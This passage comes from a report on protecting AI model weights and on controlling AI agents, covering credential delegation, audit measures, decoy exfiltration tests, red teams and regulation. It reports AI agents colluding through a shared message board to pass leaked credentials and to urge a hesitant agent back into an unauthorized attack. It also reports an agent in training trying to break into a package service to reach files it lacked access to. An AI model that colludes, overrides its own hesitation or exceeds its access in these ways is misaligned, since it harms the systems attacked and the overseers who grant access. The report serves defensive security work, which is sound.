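Passing access down a chain can only reduce it, but agents that cooperate outside the chain can combine their access. Suppose one agent may read confidential test results and another may post to a public bug tracker. Neither can publish the results alone, but if they share a folder, the first can leave the results there for the second to post.

This is roughly how the July agents worked. One found the 14 exposed credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could use them. METR found that one agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. No token recorded any of this delegation.

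The agents used the messages to persuade as well as to pass credentials. One agent stopped, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorization. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued.

Binding each credential to one agent's private key would stop other agents from using a copy, but the agent could still make requests on their behalf. Tallam proposes rules that depend on what has already happened in a session, so that an agent that has read confidential material can no longer send anything outside. To stop the two agents with the shared folder, the restriction would have to stay with the file, so that any agent that opened it would lose its right to post publicly. A laboratory that applied such rules strictly might soon have few agents left that could post publicly.

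The 1,200 agents on the message board formed about 719,000 pairs, far too many to check one by one for dangerous combinations. It is simpler to remove the places where unrelated agents can leave things for one another. If each job has its own storage and its own copy of the packages, the laboratory only has to examine combinations within each job.

### Is an agent like an insider?

A laboratory could treat an agent as an insider, like an employee with legitimate access who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. It then couldn't dismiss the agent as only a tool its user controls, and would apply measures it already uses for staff, such as narrow access and a second person's approval for exports. Someone must also be able to stop an agent in the middle of a task. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within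 30 minutes that the alert is false. In our laboratory, if the chain of delegated credentials is set up correctly, cancelling the orchestrator's credential cuts off all ten workers. Someone must also shut down the programs themselves, in case an agent has found access elsewhere.

But an insider is usually one person, while hundreds of agents may run on the same model. The earlier calculation for two-party authorization assumed that one person's corruption doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is much less likely to hold for copies of a model, because text that misleads one will often mislead the next. Copies don't all behave alike. Some of the July agents refused to join the attack, but about 58% of those that used the message board did join. A second agent running the same model is therefore a poor choice to approve the first one's exports, and a person should approve them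 instead.

The threat of dismissal or prosecution doesn't deter an agent as it might an employee. But a laboratory can run the same agent through a test thousands of times before giving it access, which no employer can do with a new engineer.

### Does narrow access stop agents from finishing their work?

One objection to narrow access is that an agent will finish less work. It may not find a file its user forgot to mention, and it loses some of the advantage of working alone whenever it has to stop and ask for access.

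There is little direct evidence on how much work is lost. Checking credentials adds very little delay in both prototypes, so most of the loss must come from refused requests and the time spent on engineering. CAPMAS's 90% gives a rough idea of the refusals, but Veski and colleagues counted correct sets of permissions, not finished tasks. OpenAI's delays show that adding controls in a hurry sets work back a lot, but they don't measure how much an agent's output falls once the controls are in place.

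Refusing access can also cause trouble. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package service to reach them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but a laboratory that gives 100 agents a day too little access will set many such tasks by accident.

An agent therefore needs a permitted way to report that it is stuck. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. In our laboratory, a worker that lacks a file could ask the researcher who started the job, and if she has access to the file, she could share it with one click. If workers made 100 of these requests a day, each of the 600 staff would receive about one a week on average. A request for anything beyond her access would go to whoever controls that resource, and a request to export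 the weights would still need approval from two people.

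## Checking that the limits hold

A laboratory can have a short access list, a weight service, a cap on outbound data and rules for agents while its weights remain easy to copy, just as 50 people could once reach a file whose access list named 10. An auditor therefore needs a few measurements that would get worse if the protection weakened, and tests that check whether those measurements are accurate.

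### Five measures

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| People who can get a usable copy of the weights | None alone, and at most 20 with a second person's approval |
| Standing grants of access to the weights | None for people, and one each for the weight service and the nightly backup |
| Time to revoke a partner's access | 15 minutes from the partner's call |
| Open exceptions to the rules | At most 3, none older than 30 days |
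| Data leaving the enclave | Never above the cap, with at most 5% of the cap unexplained |

The limit of 20 people is RAND's benchmark for SL3. The other thresholds are suggestions that suit this laboratory's design. For example, someone on call should answer within ten minutes, and a cancelled token may work for one minute more, so the 15-minute threshold leaves at least four minutes to find the right credentials.

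For the first measure, the laboratory reports the 4 engineers who release the weight service's code and 5 custodians, 9 people in total. That count leaves out a helpdesk employee who can replace a custodian's security key. It also leaves out the cloud provider's technicians if the laboratory rents its machines. The auditor should pick a few people with powerful jobs who aren't on the list and find out what each could change, rather than recount the 9.

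An expiring permission can be permanent in practice. An engineer who gets a nine-hour permission every working morning has access on about 230 days a year, yet the laboratory can truthfully report no standing permissions. The auditor should ask on how many days each person had access, and should ask for counts instead of percentages. If agents receive 11,000 short-lived credentials a day and three administrators have passwords that never expire, over 99.9% of the credentials are short-lived, but the three passwords may matter more.

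A laboratory should time revocation from when the partner calls, preferably at night, until every route rejects the partner's requests. Those routes include models the partner has fine-tuned and any vendor's platform that offers the restricted model. If the laboratory timed only the database update, it could claim to revoke access in two seconds while some routes still worked. It should report its slowest result, because one partner with a working old token still has access, even if the laboratory cut off eleven others within a minute.

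A short list of open exceptions may mean that staff have stopped asking for them and use the emergency procedure instead. The auditor can check this by comparing the list with the log of emergency access. Managers can also make an old exception look new by closing it on day 29 and opening an identical one the next morning, so the auditor can date each renewed exception from the day the original was opened.

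Traffic below the cap is also weak evidence against theft, because a thief can use whatever capacity legitimate work leaves free. If work takes up 40% of the cap of 16 kilobits per second, a thief who uses the rest can take the copy compressed 16-fold in about 20 months. The weight service logs the size of every answer, so the laboratory can subtract those sizes from the total it counts at the boundary. A thief limited to an unexplained remainder of 5% of the cap would need about 20 years. The subtraction misses data hidden inside real answers, which inference verification looks for, and data carried out on a disk.

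### Proving that a forbidden request fails

Permission analysis tools can cover every possible request, but they analyze the written policy rather than the real system, which can only be tested one request at a time.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that a laboratory test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation produces a valid proof, and that the chip rejects unsigned code. A small sample can easily miss faulty accelerators. If 1% are faulty, testing 72 gives only about an even chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires testing 299.

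A refusal is weak evidence that a limit works if the request would have failed anyway, perhaps because the tester typed the wrong address or the service was down. Testers therefore need to pair each forbidden request with one that differs in only one respect and should succeed.

| Request that must fail | Matching request that must succeed |
|---|---|
| Our researcher's account reads the weight file | The weight service's account reads it at the same address |
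| A contractor uses his macaroon one minute after it expires | He uses it one minute before |
| A login asks for the restricted model by name, without a capability for it | The same login asks for a model it covers |
| One custodian signs the export of a dummy file | Two custodians sign it |
| An enclave machine starts an unsigned program | It starts the signed version of that program |
| A worker agent reads a test outside its task | It reads the test it was given |

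Most of these tests can run automatically every night and after every software update. The tester should also check that each refusal appears in the log and that a refused attempt to read the weights sends an alert to a person, since a thief whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying.

Microsoft could have found the flaw in its token-checking software by signing a test token with a consumer key and trying to access a company account with it. This might have limited the damage from the signing key that Storm-0558 stole.

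### Trying to steal a decoy

In NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, and to test for it at intervals the organisation chooses. These tests should not use the real weights, because a successful exfiltration would put them outside the laboratory.

1. The laboratory fills a 1-terabyte file with random numbers and puts it in the enclave under the same rules as the weights.
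2. A tester starts with one realistic kind of access, such as a researcher's account or control of a single inference server.
3. She tries to get pieces of the decoy out by every route she can find, including error logs, backup lines and answers to partners.
4. She records how much got out, when the first alarm went off and when someone stopped her.

Managers can schedule the tests, but the people who watch the alarms shouldn't know the dates.

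The most useful result is how much of a compressed copy of the weights the tester could have sent out before someone stopped her. At 16-fold compression, the copy is 62.5 gigabytes. If the security team takes six hours to stop her, she can send out 43 megabytes, less than 0.1% of the copy, through a connection limited to 16 kilobits per second. Through a forgotten connection that runs at 10 megabits per second, she can send out 27 gigabytes, or 43%.

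Slow leaks need longer tests, which also let the laboratory measure its security team's daily chance of noticing a theft instead of assuming it. Suppose testers leak the decoy slowly for 200 days and the team notices twice. The best estimate is a 1% chance per day, which would be enough to catch nearly every thief who needs a year. But with only two detections, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.12%, and a thief who needs a year would then finish 64% of the time. A laboratory that wants to rely on its monitoring therefore needs many more than 200 test days.

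### Outside red teams

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Outsiders are useful on a red team because they don't share the staff's beliefs about which routes are impossible.

The auditor should read the terms of a test attack before its result. If the laboratory did not allow attacks through its vendors' software or attempts to trick its staff, a failed attack is evidence only about the remaining routes. The test is more useful if the attacking team starts inside, with an ordinary employee's laptop and login, because some real attacker will probably get that far. DARPA's helicopter trial gave its attackers this kind of head start.

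A red team of six people working for six weeks puts in 36 person-weeks. An SL5 attacker with 1,000 people for three years has 156,000, more than 4,000 times as many. If the red team fails, that is some evidence that the laboratory would withstand criminals, but almost none that it would withstand a leading state. A successful attack is more informative because it shows the laboratory a specific route to close. The auditor should ask what the last red team found, what the laboratory fixed, and whether anyone has tried the same route again.

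### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents used flaws in other companies' sales, HR and IT software. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

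Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into the company's own software and had given up. This account and the 12-hour figure can both be right if the 12 hours exclude the failed attempts.

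Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests the monitoring missed the rest. The company cut off Cathedral's access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It also disabled the software and notified federal authorities (Batista, 2026, *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas*, in Portuguese).

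Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws, but Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all its testing and overstated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum. The affected vendors and the flaws remain unnamed, so outsiders can't check much of either account.

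The outcome is consistent with a real separation between Anthropic's business systems and its weights, but it wasn't a test of it. None of these accounts describes an attempt to get from those systems to the weights, and a team that kept its access to a minimum might well have stopped before trying. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach the weights is also weaker than a claim that it could not have.

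Attackers can also use business systems to prepare for a later theft, because private messages and salary records can reveal who works with the weights and who might accept a bribe. In our laboratory, an HR system that creates accounts for new staff, or an IT system that replaces lost security keys, could itself be a route to the weights. The laboratory can test this by giving its next red team control of those systems at the start and asking it to steal the decoy.

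### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code's security measures protect "unreleased" model parameters, meaning weights that the developer hasn't published for download. A model that customers can only query still counts. Signatories say which attackers they intend to stop, and the list has to include insiders. They then commit to measures in several areas:

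- **Access limits.** The developer keeps a register of where the weights are stored, encrypts them, and monitors access to them.
- **Interface hardening.** Only people and software that need to reach the weights may do so. The developer reviews the interfaces they use and restricts what can leak through them, for example by limiting the rate of output.
- **Insider threats.** The developer screens people who could get access to the weights, and runs models in sandboxes so that a model can't copy itself out.

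A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so an auditor has to judge results as well as check for the listed controls.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. It must follow that framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that promises less has less to violate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

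Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. SB 53, by contrast, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not qualify.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. For people who reach the weights through an interface, it states that the provisioning of access "may be monitored and logged". A company that logged nothing would comply with that sentence, so an auditor couldn't fail OpenAI on it. The framework also cites stronger evidence, including red teams, penetration tests and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside auditor checks whether controls worked as the company described them over a period of months. This helps guard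 against carelessness, but it doesn't measure whether a capable attacker could get past the controls.

### How little outsiders can verify

OpenAI's framework doesn't give enough information to work out any of the laboratory's five measures, and other companies' documents have similar gaps. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

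The benchmark is demanding, and it comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most of them could do much better by adopting what others already do. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without a clear reason. OpenAI now promises to publish a log of material changes, with justifications, within 30 days, which should make such changes easier to spot.

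These scores cover all of a company's risk management, not just security, and they measure what the company promises rather than what it does. A company with excellent security and a vague document would score badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes security as uneven across developers, but companies don't publish most of the details needed to rank them.

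### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own ASL-3 security standard, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. The critic said that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights. The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but objected that Anthropic had promised to withstand one.

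Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the ASL-3 protections covered cloud environments without exception, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Another staff member said the standard didn't cover this threat, because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. He counted people at partner companies with authorized access to the weights as sophisticated insiders.

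The standard's criterion for such insiders was access to "systems that process model weights", which anyone at a cloud provider who can get to the machines might meet. The critic estimated that this covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The member of staff said he had understood the phrase to mean authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the text was worded differently. His reading exempts fewer people, but it means that the standard has to cover attacks by a data centre manager who can open the server room without being authorized to access the weights.

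He guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he wasn't confident. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed to keep its own operators out of customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. The cheap memory attacks of 2025 support that answer in general, but whether they would work on the machines that run Claude depends on details that Anthropic and its partners keep confidential.

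The critic seems to be right about the wording. Few readers would expect a promise to stop corporate spies to exclude the companies that own the machines. Outsiders can't tell whether those companies could have taken the weights, and Anthropic could settle the question only by letting an independent tester try. Our laboratory should count its cloud provider's staff among the people who can copy the weights until a tester with physical access to the rented machines has tried and failed to read the decoy.
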